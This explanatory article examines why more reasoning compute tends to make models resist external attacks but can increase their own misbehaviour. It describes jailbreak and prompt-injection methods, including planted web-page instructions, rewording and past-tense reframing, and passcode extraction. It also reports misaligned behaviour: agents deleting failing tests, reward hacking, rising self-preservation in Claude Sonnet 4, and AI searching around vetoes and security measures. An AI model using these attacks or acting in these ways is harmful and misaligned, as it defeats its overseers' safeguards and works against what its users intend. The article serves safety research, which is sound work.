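# External adversaries, the model's own optimization, and the safety effects of extra reasoning compute

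## Reasoning compute and the two trends to be explained

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it answers. Users can make it write more or less of that work, and since early 2025 researchers have been measuring how the amount affects safety. Models with more room to reason are often harder to trick into breaking their rules, but in some tests they are also more likely to misbehave when nobody is tricking them. One proposed explanation is that the push towards misbehaviour comes from an attacker outside the model in the first case and from the model itself in the second.

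Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. An ordinary chatbot begins its answer with the first token. A reasoning model first works through the task step by step, in text that Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* calls a reasoning trace, and then answers. Raschka cautions that the word "reasoning" does not imply that the model reasons as people do. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem.

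Developers mostly get this behaviour through reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025 that gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek also checked that the trace sat between the right markers, but backtracking and self-correction appeared even though it did not grade the steps inside the trace.

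The tokens a model generates before it answers or acts are its reasoning compute, also called test-time or inference-time compute. Using more of it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. So if the same model behaves worse after 10,000 tokens of reasoning than after 500, the cause is something in the run.

### Three ways to vary it

The simplest way to control reasoning compute is to set a token budget. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide to earlier Claude models, shows a request with a budget of 10,000 tokens, and AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026) describes the number as a maximum for internal reasoning. Some experimenters only ask the model in the prompt to stay within the budget, while others use software to cut it off when it reaches the limit.

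Most current models offer a named effort level instead. OpenAI's settings run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though few models accept all of them. Developers have to train a model to respond to these labels. Raschka sketches how the company Thinking Machines probably did it for its Inkling model: put the effort level in the prompt during reinforcement learning, and charge the model for every token it writes. In outline the reward is

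R = R_task − λ(e) · ℓ

where R_task is the score for the answer, ℓ is the number of tokens, and λ(e) is the price per token at effort level e. Low effort means a high price, so the model learns to be brief when it sees a low setting. (The company has not published its exact formula.) *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which the penalty is heaviest at the lowest setting and decays exponentially as the setting rises.

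An effort level therefore means whatever the developer's training made it mean. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) notes that implementations vary and that providers only partly disclose them. Levels can differ even between models from the same company. Anthropic's *Effort* warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of thinking at a given level than Claude Sonnet 5 did. Evaluation software can hide these differences. UK AISI's *Reasoning* explains that the testing tool Inspect gives researchers one effort option and translates it for each provider. We therefore learn little from comparing "high" on one model with "high" on another.

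The effect of extra reasoning is also harder to isolate in tests of agents, meaning models that take actions such as running code or browsing. Anthropic's effort setting applies to all the tokens a model produces, and lower effort also brings fewer tool calls. Raising it can give an agent more actions as well as more reasoning, and either could cause an increase in misbehaviour.

The third method is to force the model to stop or continue reasoning, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) called budget forcing in *s1*. To stop the model, they inserted the marker that ends the trace, and the model went straight to its answer. To prolong the reasoning, they blocked that marker and added "Wait". In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after "Wait" is added and gets three. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses a stricter version that keeps adding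 "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact length.

Forcing gives tight control over length, but extra tokens don't necessarily help. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's score on a competition mathematics test from 50% to 57%, about two more problems out of 30, before the gains flattened. Blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), adding "Wait" lengthened the output of a model trained under a 4,000-token limit but did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning.

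### Requested effort and actual reasoning

Reasoning effort, which is a setting, can be a poor guide to reasoning compute, which is the number of tokens used. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) asked the small open model Qwen3-8B to reason for 256 tokens, and it used 433 on average. When asked for 1,024, it used 735. The model drifted towards the length the problem seemed to need.

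Even a real limit on thinking can have no effect if the model never gets near it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote robot programs under thinking budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request. A typical request used only around 400 tokens. The median total for a first program, which took many requests, was 17,800 tokens under the larger budget and 18,600 under the smaller one.

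Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, infer from two open OpenAI models that the effort level acts mainly as an upper limit on reasoning length. On arithmetic, high effort produced traces about as long as low effort did, and across all six tasks, the task affected trace length far more than the effort setting did. Their conclusion seems too strong as a general claim, because their tasks were mostly short puzzles that needed little reasoning, and Raschka reports that effort clearly changes response length in the same family of models. Still, their results make a flat safety curve hard to interpret until someone has checked that the amount of reasoning changed at all.

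A reasoning trace can be long because an experimenter imposed the length or because the model kept going without being told to. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested both cases in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. For imposed reasoning, they requested different budgets. For natural reasoning, they mentioned no budget, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Every question appears at every rank, so hard questions don't cluster at the long end. However, the ranking doesn't show why a particular response was long, and a model may write more because it is already confused.

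*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, shows that comparing different models can give a different result from varying the effort of each one. Across ten models, those that spent more reasoning tokens tended to fail more often (a correlation of −0.70), which on its own would suggest that reasoning does harm. But when the experimenters raised each model's effort from low to high, five improved, four stayed about the same and only one got worse. The claim at issue is about what happens when a model is given more compute, so imposing more reasoning is the better test, provided the model uses the extra tokens.

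### Misuse, jailbreaks, prompt injection and misaligned tendencies

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks by who has the bad intent. Misuse happens when a user deliberately asks for something harmful that the developer does not want the model to provide. For example, a student misuses a chatbot in a small way by asking it to disguise a plagiarized essay. If the chatbot helps, its response is an example of misuse compliance.

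If the chatbot refuses, the student might ask it to play a character in a novel, a retired forger of term papers who explains how he worked. This is a jailbreak, an input designed to get forbidden output from a model that would otherwise refuse. Besides role-play, *Safety Context Injection* (2026) lists obscure wording, hidden intent and splitting a request over several turns.

In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that the model handles, and the user is often innocent. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a demonstration against Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat program Slack, in which instructions hidden in a public message let an attacker extract confidential data from private channels. A taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this indirect injection from direct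 injection, in which the attacker prompts the model himself. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy lists misuse violations separately from both.

All of these cases involve an external adversary, a person or program outside the model that chooses inputs to make the model break its rules. Attacker effort is the number of attempts, the prompt length or the amount of computation the adversary uses. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get the output the adversary wants.

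A misaligned tendency is a disposition to act against what developers or users intend when no outside adversary is pushing for it. For example, a coding assistant asked to fix a bug so that the tests pass might delete the failing test. This is also specification gaming, which means scoring well on a task's stated measure in a way its designers did not intend. Shah and colleagues define misalignment more narrowly, as harm the system causes knowingly, though they interpret "knowingly" very broadly.

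A plain mistake differs from misalignment. An AI might, for example, overload a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Longer reasoning can produce more mistakes too. In one test, Gema and colleagues told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but right only 85–90% of the time with a lot. Inverse scaling means that results get worse as a resource, here reasoning compute, increases. The term covers mistakes such as miscounting fruit as well as misaligned behavior such as deleting a test, so inverse scaling alone is not evidence of a misaligned tendency.

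### How to read a safety curve

The usual graph puts reasoning compute on the horizontal axis, often on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the number of tokens by the same factor. The vertical axis shows how often something bad happens. If an attack works 40 times in 100 when the model uses 500 reasoning tokens and 10 times in 100 when it uses 5,000, the line slopes down, and more reasoning has made the model safer against that attack. An upward slope, for example in how often the model deletes failing tests, is inverse scaling. Some papers plot accuracy or refusals instead, which reverses the meaning of the slopes.

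Small slopes are weak evidence of a trend. Gema and colleagues called an accuracy trend inverse only if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. By that rule, many of their model-task combinations were flat or noisy. They also plotted each point at the average number of tokens the model used rather than the number requested, since the two can differ.

Results at the low-compute end of a curve can also mislead. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B with a hard limit of 256 tokens for trace and answer together, the trace used all of them and the model never reached an answer. In a jailbreak test that would count as a failed attack, and the model would look safe at low compute only because it hadn't answered.

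Attacks add a second variable, the attacker's effort. Zaremba and colleagues therefore often plot a map instead of a line, with the model's reasoning compute on the horizontal axis and the attacker's resources on the vertical axis. Reading horizontally shows what happens when the model reasons more and the attacker's resources stay fixed, while reading diagonally shows what happens when both increase, which may be quite different.

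### The two trends and the asymmetry argument

Zaremba and colleagues found that many attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. Neither trend is universal. Attackers kept finding phrasings that got past the o1 models where the rules were ambiguous, and *Safety Context Injection* argues that a long reasoning trace can itself give an attacker more to exploit, because the model can partially comply while working towards its answer. The self-preservation result varied from model to model.

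The asymmetry argument is one possible explanation for both trends. An external adversary chooses an input, and if the attacker's effort is fixed, that input stays the same while the model reasons about it. The model can use all the extra reasoning for defence, either to notice the trick or to check the request against the rules. When the model has a misaligned tendency, the model itself does the optimizing that serves the tendency, so it can use extra reasoning for that too, perhaps to find a loophole in a test or to justify ignoring an instruction. On this view, more reasoning should improve safety against misuse and reduce it when the problem originates in the model. It remains to be checked whether the experiments fit that prediction and, if they do, whether the asymmetry is the reason.

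## The asymmetry argument and what it predicts

The asymmetry argument combines a claim about attackers with one about misaligned models, and a reader could reasonably accept one and reject the other. The full argument has five premises. In them, "pressure" means that a person or process selects inputs or plans because they lead to the failure.

1. In misuse, the pressure towards failure comes from outside the model.
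2. That pressure does not grow when the model gets more reasoning compute.
3. The added compute serves the model's defence.
4. In misalignment, the pressure comes from the model itself.
5. The added compute serves the misaligned tendency more than it serves any check on that tendency.

As a model reasons for longer, attacks on it should fail more often if premises 1 to 3 are true, and a misaligned model should misbehave more often if premises 4 and 5 are true. Premise 1 holds almost by definition, because misuse involves a person who wants the harmful output. Premise 2 depends on the attacker, although an experimenter can make it true by running the same attacks at every effort level. Premise 4 is not true by definition, because a model can act against its developers' intentions out of habit or confusion, without selecting anything. In that case, there is no pressure for the extra compute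 to strengthen.

The distinction between external adversaries and the model's own optimization is open to dispute. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. It argues that once AIs are agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something autonomously. If a user tells an agent to break into a company's network, the user supplies the goal but the agent searches for a way in. Once it has agreed to help, more reasoning probably makes it better at finding one. So premises 1 to 3 are plausible only as claims about whether the model agrees to help, and they give no reassurance about how much damage follows once it has.

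### An attacker with a fixed number of tries

Suppose an attacker gets N tries at a jailbreak, each try works with chance p, and the tries are independent. All of them fail with chance (1 − p)^N, so at least one works with chance

1 − (1 − p)^N

The simplest way to account for reasoning is to assume that it lowers p. In the table below, p halves each time the model gets more compute. The numbers are hypothetical.

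| Chance per try (p) | Success with 100 tries | Tries, if the attacker doubles them at each step | Success with those tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 87% | 100 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 200 | 87% |
| 0.005 | 39% | 400 | 87% |

With 100 tries, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls from 87% to 39%. If he doubles his tries each time p halves, his chance stays at about 87%, because for small p it depends on the expected number of successes, Np, which doesn't change. The result therefore depends on the assumption that his effort stays fixed. If N grows, his chance falls only if p falls faster. Even when his chance stays the same, the extra reasoning helps the defender, since the attacker now needs 400 tries to achieve what once took 100. But modest reductions in p give little protection against someone with plenty of tries. Reducing the success rate to 5% against 100 tries requires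 a p of about 0.0005, a fortieth of its starting value in the example.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived this formula for models that repeatedly attempt a mathematics problem, and applied it to attackers who repeatedly attempt a jailbreak. They checked it against jailbreaks of several leading models on 159 harmful prompts, and it fitted each prompt individually. The average success rate across all the prompts usually approached 100% much more slowly, because p varies between prompts and a few very resistant ones hold the average down.

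This variation affects how much a given improvement helps. Suppose that half of an attacker's prompts have a p of 0.04 and the rest can never work. The average p is 0.02, as in the first row of the table, but after 100 tries he has succeeded on only 49% of the prompts, and further tries will barely help. So a persistent attacker will eventually beat a model that uses its extra reasoning to make every prompt a little less likely to work, but he will never succeed on prompts that the extra reasoning has made impossible.

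Real attempts are often not independent either. In one set-up, Zaremba and colleagues used a smaller reasoning model as the attacker and gave it up to 25 attempts, with feedback on its failures before each new one. Such an attacker can raise p from one attempt to the next by spending reasoning compute of its own. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) also note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning helps less when attackers have gradients (which show how small changes to an input affect the output) or can attack through images and other non-text inputs.

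The example also assumes premise 3, that extra reasoning lowers p. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack: it must tell instructions apart from data, safety rules must exist, it must know them, and it must apply them to unfamiliar inputs. Their experiments show that reasoning helps with the last condition but provide no evidence about the others. If the rules are vague, p may stay the same however long the model thinks.

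A little reasoning can even raise p. On some arithmetic tasks, the attacker tried to make the model give seven times the correct answer, and at first the attack worked better as compute increased. Zaremba and colleagues think the model initially had too little compute to follow the attacker's pattern. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also points out that earlier work assumed a deployment in which the attacker can't see the reasoning.

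### A model that does its own searching

In a case with no attacker, a coding agent has to make some tests pass and considers n plans before it acts. Each plan has a 0.02 chance of being an exploit, such as deleting the failing test, and the agent uses an exploit if it finds one. These numbers are also illustrative. The chance that it finds at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^n, which is 18% for 10 plans and 87% for 100.

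The attacker's formula applies here too, but the model's compute enters it in a different place, which is the asymmetry in its simplest form. In the jailbreak example, the attacker supplies the compute for the tries, and the model's reasoning lowers the chance that each one works. In the coding example, the model's own reasoning compute goes into the tries.

But considering more plans raises the exploit rate only if the agent ranks its plans by a measure on which exploits score highest, perhaps the number of passing tests. In practice, premise 4 amounts to this condition. If the agent instead picked at random among its plans, it would pick an exploit 2% of the time whether it had considered 10 or 100.

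The agent may also check its plans against what the user wanted, and extra reasoning can improve the check. Suppose the check catches 10% of exploits when the agent considers 10 plans and 90% when it considers 100. If the agent falls back on an honest plan as soon as the check catches an exploit, it misbehaves about 16% of the time with little reasoning and 9% with a lot. In this example, more reasoning makes the agent safer even though it finds far more exploits. Whether extra reasoning makes the agent more or less safe therefore depends on premise 5, which concerns whether the search improves faster than the check.

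It also depends on what happens after a veto. An agent that drops one exploit may simply carry on looking for another.

| Plans considered | Exploits the check catches | Misbehaviour with no check | Misbehaviour if a veto ends the search | Misbehaviour if the search resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 90% | 87% | 9% | 18% |

If the search resumes, the safety gain disappears, because the agent considers ten times as many plans while the share of exploits the check misses falls only ninefold, from 90% to 10%. The check would have to catch about 91% of exploits at high effort to keep misbehaviour from rising.

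*Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this sort of resumed search. The article appeared on Arbital, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, published many of his ideas about alignment. In its main example, programmers build an AI to make people happy. With more computing power, the AI starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug they haven't penalized, then to paying humans to administer the heroin. Each penalty removes one option, and the search settles on the most similar option that remains. Yudkowsky expects this when the system selects actions by their consequences, the domain is too rich for anyone to list every bad option, and the system has no full specification of what people value.

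In a comment on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the basic point but doubted that it would matter much. He thought sensible developers wouldn't build a system that maximizes an explicit goal and then patch it with penalties, because that design is hopeless for many other reasons. The reply was that advanced systems will probably maximize something over a rich set of options whatever their designers intend. This disagreement also applies to reasoning models. A model will stop looking for similar exploits if it treats a veto as information about what the user wants, but will keep looking if it treats the veto as an obstacle.

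Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, set out two possibilities before running their tests. If models exploit tasks by instinct and reason in broadly aligned ways, more reasoning gives them a chance to reconsider. If the gaming is purposeful, more reasoning should produce more of it. They found a weak overall increase in gaming, with mixed results across tasks. This is roughly what one would expect if reasoning improves both the search for exploits and the check against them, and neither effect is stronger on every task.

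### Selecting among many answers

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) treat search behind an imperfect check more formally in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, although the search takes place outside the reasoning trace. The system they study draws N answers to the same prompt, discards those that a safety filter flags, and returns the remaining answer that a separate reward model scores highest. The filter inevitably misses some unsafe answers. If a share ε of all answers are unsafe, get past the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.01, this lower bound is about 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

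So a filter can be very accurate on average and still fail under heavy search. If one answer in 1,000 is of this dangerous type, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of returning one. Wachi and colleagues prove a more general version in which the unsafe answers only have to dominate among the very highest scores as N grows, rather than outscore all the safe ones.

The simulation also supports the point about picking at random. Unsafe choices rose from 2.3% with one sample to nearly 100% with 8,192 when the system chose the top-scoring answer, but stayed near 2.3% when it chose at random from the answers that had passed the filter.

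With real language models the effect was much smaller, and its direction depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers from a small Qwen model for each of 714 test prompts, drawn from collections of harmful requests, and used a separate classifier to decide which answers were unsafe. Under one reward model, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. Under another, with the same answers and the same filter, it fell to 6.8% because that reward model more often ranked a safe answer first.

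This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but only indirect evidence about reasoning models. The samples were independent, whereas a reasoning model builds on what it has already tried within a trace. Wachi and colleagues suspect that adaptive search could amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they did not test this. Because the prompts asked for harmful content, some of the pressure came from the user, so the experiment doesn't isolate any tendency of the model itself.

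*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that as a system selects harder on an imperfect score, the true quality of the chosen answer improves throughout, worsens throughout, or switches once from one to the other. The theorem holds under conditions that cover the usual best-of-N method, but it doesn't cover reasoning within a trace. If traces behave similarly, a comparison of low effort with high effort could easily miss a turning point between them, and the measured slope would depend on which two settings the experimenter picked.

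### Learned optimization and the omnipotence test

The idea that a model might use its own computation against its developers is older than reasoning models. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for good weights. The model that training produces may also be an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

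They also asked when training would produce a model that searches at run time, rather than one that relies on heuristics worked out in advance. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, the model will face K different situations that each call for a different policy, and it costs f(x) bits to build a model that can do x bits of search when it runs. Training has to spread whatever is left over all K situations, while the model can put its own search entirely into the situation at hand. The best choice of x is then the one that maximizes

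(P − f(x)) / K + x

If 1,000 bits are left over for 500 situations, each situation gets only 2 bits. The more varied the tasks, the greater the advantage of doing the work at run time. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications, but it suggests why developers of general-purpose agents might end up with models that search.

Two of their other conjectures apply quite directly to reasoning models. They expected run-time search to be more likely when a model can store intermediate results, as it can in a reasoning trace, and less likely when training penalizes running time. Some developers apply roughly this sort of penalty to each token during training, and it is lowest at high effort. But Hubinger and colleagues warned that a time penalty could backfire. If a model does become an optimizer, the penalty may favour one that pursues an easily computed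 stand-in for the intended goal, because working out the real goal takes longer.

The closest precedent for premise 5 is what Hubinger and colleagues call suboptimality alignment, in which a misaligned model behaves well only because its reasoning is limited in some way. They imagine a model with two ways to reach its objective, a simple one that its developers would accept and a complicated one that they wouldn't. At first the model finds only the simple one and behaves well. After running for long enough, it finds the complicated one and stops behaving well. A safety test at low effort would miss this. The example is hypothetical, and Hubinger and colleagues thought the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers. Whether current language models are optimizers in their sense depends on how the models work internally, not on how they behave.

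Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, turned a similar worry into a design standard. An AI fails the test if suddenly knowing every fact and being able to bring about any outcome it chose would lead to a bad result. He counts such a failure as a bug in the current design, even if the AI is nowhere near having those powers. He compares it to a rocket whose software would crash during a rare alignment of four planets. NASA wouldn't accept that flaw just because the next alignment is a century away.

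The coding agent fails this test whether it considers 10 plans or 100. It misbehaves less often at 10 because it has searched less. As n grows without limit, the agent is certain to find an exploit, and if it resumes its search after each veto, any check that misses a fixed share of exploits will eventually let one through. But failing the test doesn't mean a model will misbehave at any effort level people actually use. Yudkowsky was setting a standard for very advanced AI and was not forecasting how models would behave at particular token budgets.

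The test is a special case of what Yudkowsky calls the non-adversarial principle, the rule that an AI's design should never put it in conflict with the people who operate it. On this view, if an AI is searching for a way around a security measure, the design has already failed, even if its programmers are confident that the search will find nothing. Yudkowsky still wants barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence. Extra reasoning compute gives his rule some practical importance, because a search that finds nothing in 500 tokens may succeed with 50,000.

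Yudkowsky mostly stressed the similarities between external adversaries and a model's own optimization. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares an AI that powerfully optimizes its own criterion with an intelligent adversary in cryptography, and finds that they cause many of the same failures. The main difference it draws is that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right. The asymmetry argument adds a difference in who gets the compute. A developer who gives a misaligned model more tokens speeds up its search, whereas a cryptographer who buys a faster computer doesn't speed up the people trying to break her code.

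### Predictions

Someone who accepts all five premises should expect the following results.

1. When the attacks stay the same, the attack success rate falls as reasoning compute rises.
2. That fall shrinks, and may disappear, when attacker effort rises along with reasoning compute.
3. Extra reasoning helps little where the safety rules are ambiguous. Where the attacker can read or steer the reasoning it may do harm, because it no longer serves only the defence.
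4. With no attacker present, misaligned behaviour rises with reasoning compute, but only in models that have a misaligned tendency to begin with. If a model would never use an exploit, considering more plans makes no difference.
5. The rise is largest for exploits that are hard to find. When the exploit is obvious, more searching adds nothing and extra reasoning can only improve the check, so misbehaviour should stay level or fall. One of the tasks that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built suits this test well, since the prompt tells the model which wrong answer will score highly.
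6. A better check flattens the rise or reverses it. For example, a developer might train the model to compare each plan with the user's intentions before acting, and to stop looking for shortcuts once it has rejected one.
7. The same model shows opposite slopes for the same harmful act, depending on where the pressure comes from. Suppose that with more reasoning a coding agent deletes failing tests less often when a prompt injection tells it to, and more often when nobody does. That would be strong support for the argument. If both rates rise together, something other than the location of the optimizer is probably responsible.

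## More reasoning against an attacker of fixed effort

The easiest of these predictions to test is that a fixed set of attacks succeeds less often as the model reasons for longer. The test only requires keeping the attacks the same and varying the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues ran a broad set of such tests in January 2025 on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers usually defend against attacks with adversarial training, which means training the model on examples of attacks, and this works best on attacks they anticipated. Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for these tests, and in the text experiments they didn't warn the models what to expect. They only let the models reason for longer, as a user might to get a better answer to a mathematics problem.

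### Sums, web pages and known jailbreaks

Most of the tests use artificial tasks. In one, the model gets a sum, such as 74 + 98, and a marked block of text that its instructions tell it to ignore. The attacker writes the block to try to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Other tests do the same with multiplication and harder mathematics problems. Each problem has one right answer and each attack has one target, so it is clear whether an attack succeeded.

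In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the block with examples of the wrong answers he wants, hoping the model will copy the pattern. Longer blocks made the attack succeed more often, but at any given length, the success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer.

Zaremba and colleagues also tried an attack that ordinary users could not carry out because it requires access to the model's internals. They inserted "soft tokens", strings of numbers that need not correspond to any word, and tuned them with gradients to make the model give the wrong answer. More reasoning helped on nearly all tasks, but an attacker with enough soft tokens still did quite well at the highest reasoning levels tested. The models struggled most when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

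The web test was closer to real use. The model had to answer a factual question from a web page that contained the answer, but the attacker had planted instructions in the page for the model to output "COMPROMISED". Repeating the instructions more times made the attack stronger, but with enough reasoning its success rate fell to zero in most settings. The rate also came close to zero when the model read a series of search results and only the last one contained the attack.

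The jailbreak test combined 60 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with 35 known jailbreaks from social media and research papers. It scored each model on the worst 10% of its responses to each request, which is three or four of the 35. This simulates an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best for the request. Even by this strict measure, robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning.

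### Forty people attacking by hand

Known jailbreaks don't adapt to the model, so Zaremba and colleagues also hired 40 red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers tried to make o1-preview break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The model ran at five levels of reasoning, and the red-teamers did not know which one they were facing. They continued until they had 20 working prompts for each level. Zaremba and colleagues then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

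| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

If the attempts were roughly independent, an average of 11.0 attempts per success means that each had about a 9% chance of working, and an average of 22.6 means about 4%. Going from the lowest reasoning level to the highest roughly halved the attacker's chance per attempt. The gain is useful but modest, and 20 successes per level is a small sample. The middle three levels can't be told apart.

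The transferred attacks are the cleaner test of fixed effort, because nobody changed the prompts between levels. Almost all the improvement came by level 3, and about a fifth of the attacks still worked at level 5. The comparison favours the higher levels a little, because the lowest level was tested only on prompts that had already worked against a model with more reasoning, and the highest only on prompts that had worked against a model with less. Some of the fall from 36% to 19% may therefore come from the difference in prompts.

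### Where more reasoning didn't help

Attack success rose early when the attacker wanted seven times the right answer, and comparisons between models show a similar pattern. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, describes it as a capability threshold. Some attacks require the model to decode or follow a complicated instruction. Models below the threshold can't do this, so they respond harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. Once a model is capable enough, the attack works unless safety training covers that form of instruction. Raising reasoning effort from a very low setting could therefore make some attacks easier.

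In the more serious exception, Zaremba and colleagues gave their attacking model a harmful request and let it reword the request however it liked. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning by the target model. In one case, it replaced a request for ways to hide dangerous plans from other people with a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. An informative answer would still have been relevant to the original request, but the new wording gave the target model no obvious reason to refuse.

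Putting requests into the past tense had a similar effect. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time with the original requests, but success reached 25% with questions about how people used to do the same things. More reasoning did not clearly reduce that rate. In one example, the model described how academics had historically got away with plagiarism. The automated grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, although Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in it.

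The researchers concluded that the problem was ambiguity. The grader scored answers on whether they were useful for the original harmful purpose, while the model checked whether the request it received broke the rules. If the rules allow the model to answer a question about privacy tools, more reasoning won't make answering it a violation.

The best evidence for the ambiguity explanation is a comparison with a set of internal OpenAI rules that are unambiguous. An attacking model could again reword its prompts freely, but here more reasoning did make the attacks less successful, which suggests that the freedom to reword was not enough to cancel the benefit of reasoning. Even if ambiguity is the explanation, someone who wants the information still gets it, whether the model broke a rule or followed a loose one.

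### Clear rules and vague ones

Zaremba and colleagues compare a model under attack to a judge. A legislature writes the law, and the judge applies it to cases the legislature may not have foreseen. More time to think can help the judge apply a clear law to a strange case, but it can't fix a law that is full of loopholes.

In the arithmetic tests, the researchers themselves met the first three of the four conditions for a safe response. Markers separated the attacker's text from the problem, and the prompt stated exactly what to do with that text. The model only had to apply the rule while the attacker tried to confuse it, and reasoning helped a great deal. In the rewording test, the model had no clear rule to apply, and reasoning hardly helped.

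Zaremba and colleagues made this choice deliberately to isolate the effect of reasoning from the quality of the rules. The arithmetic results are therefore good evidence that reasoning helps a model apply clear rules, but weak evidence of how much it would help a deployed chatbot, whose rules are often vague and which reads web pages where the dangerous text isn't marked.

### The same test on open models

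Wu and colleagues repeated the exercise in July 2025 on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to set the length of the reasoning, from 100 tokens to 16,000, and in this part of the study they judged only the final answer. (Counting what appears in the reasoning itself gives a very different result.)

The prompt injections were mild. In one, the model had to explain a statute, and the accompanying passage about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ended with a request to say what a book is mainly made of. Ignoring the extra request counted as resisting. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, resisted about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000.

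They found a similar gain for prompt extraction, which Zaremba and colleagues had not tested. In this attack, the model's instructions contain a secret passcode, and the attacker tries to extract it, for example by asking the model to rewrite its instructions as computer code. QwQ-32B withheld the passcode about 60% of the time at the smallest reasoning budget and 80% at the largest.

On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 plainly harmful requests in 45 categories, the reasoning budget made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests at every budget, and the other models' refusal rates also varied only slightly.

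Wu and colleagues credit the gains to the rules in their prompts. They told the models not to follow instructions in the data and not to reveal secrets, and longer reasoning gave the models more chance to notice and obey these rules. They added no such rule for the harmful requests and relied on what the models had learned in training. They suggest the results differ because harmful requests are inherently ambiguous, but the missing rule could also explain the difference. Separating these explanations would require rerunning the harmful requests with a clear policy in the prompt.

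The measured improvement also depends on the range of budgets tested. A model that has to answer after 100 tokens may not have finished assessing the situation, so some of the improvement may come from letting it complete its normal reasoning. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) found no benefit from budget forcing for Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini-reasoning on tasks with conflicting instructions. It attributes this to the models already writing "wait" and extending their reasoning without being forced. If that is right, cutting a model's reasoning short lowers performance more than extending it past its usual length raises it.

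### The RICH hypothesis

Attacks on images differ in that their success rate levelled off far above zero as reasoning increased. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 with vision on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with small pixel changes that people barely notice but that cause AI models to misidentify the object. McDonald and colleagues point out that these attacks succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level shown. This happened even though the attacker's effort was completely fixed, since the pictures already existed.

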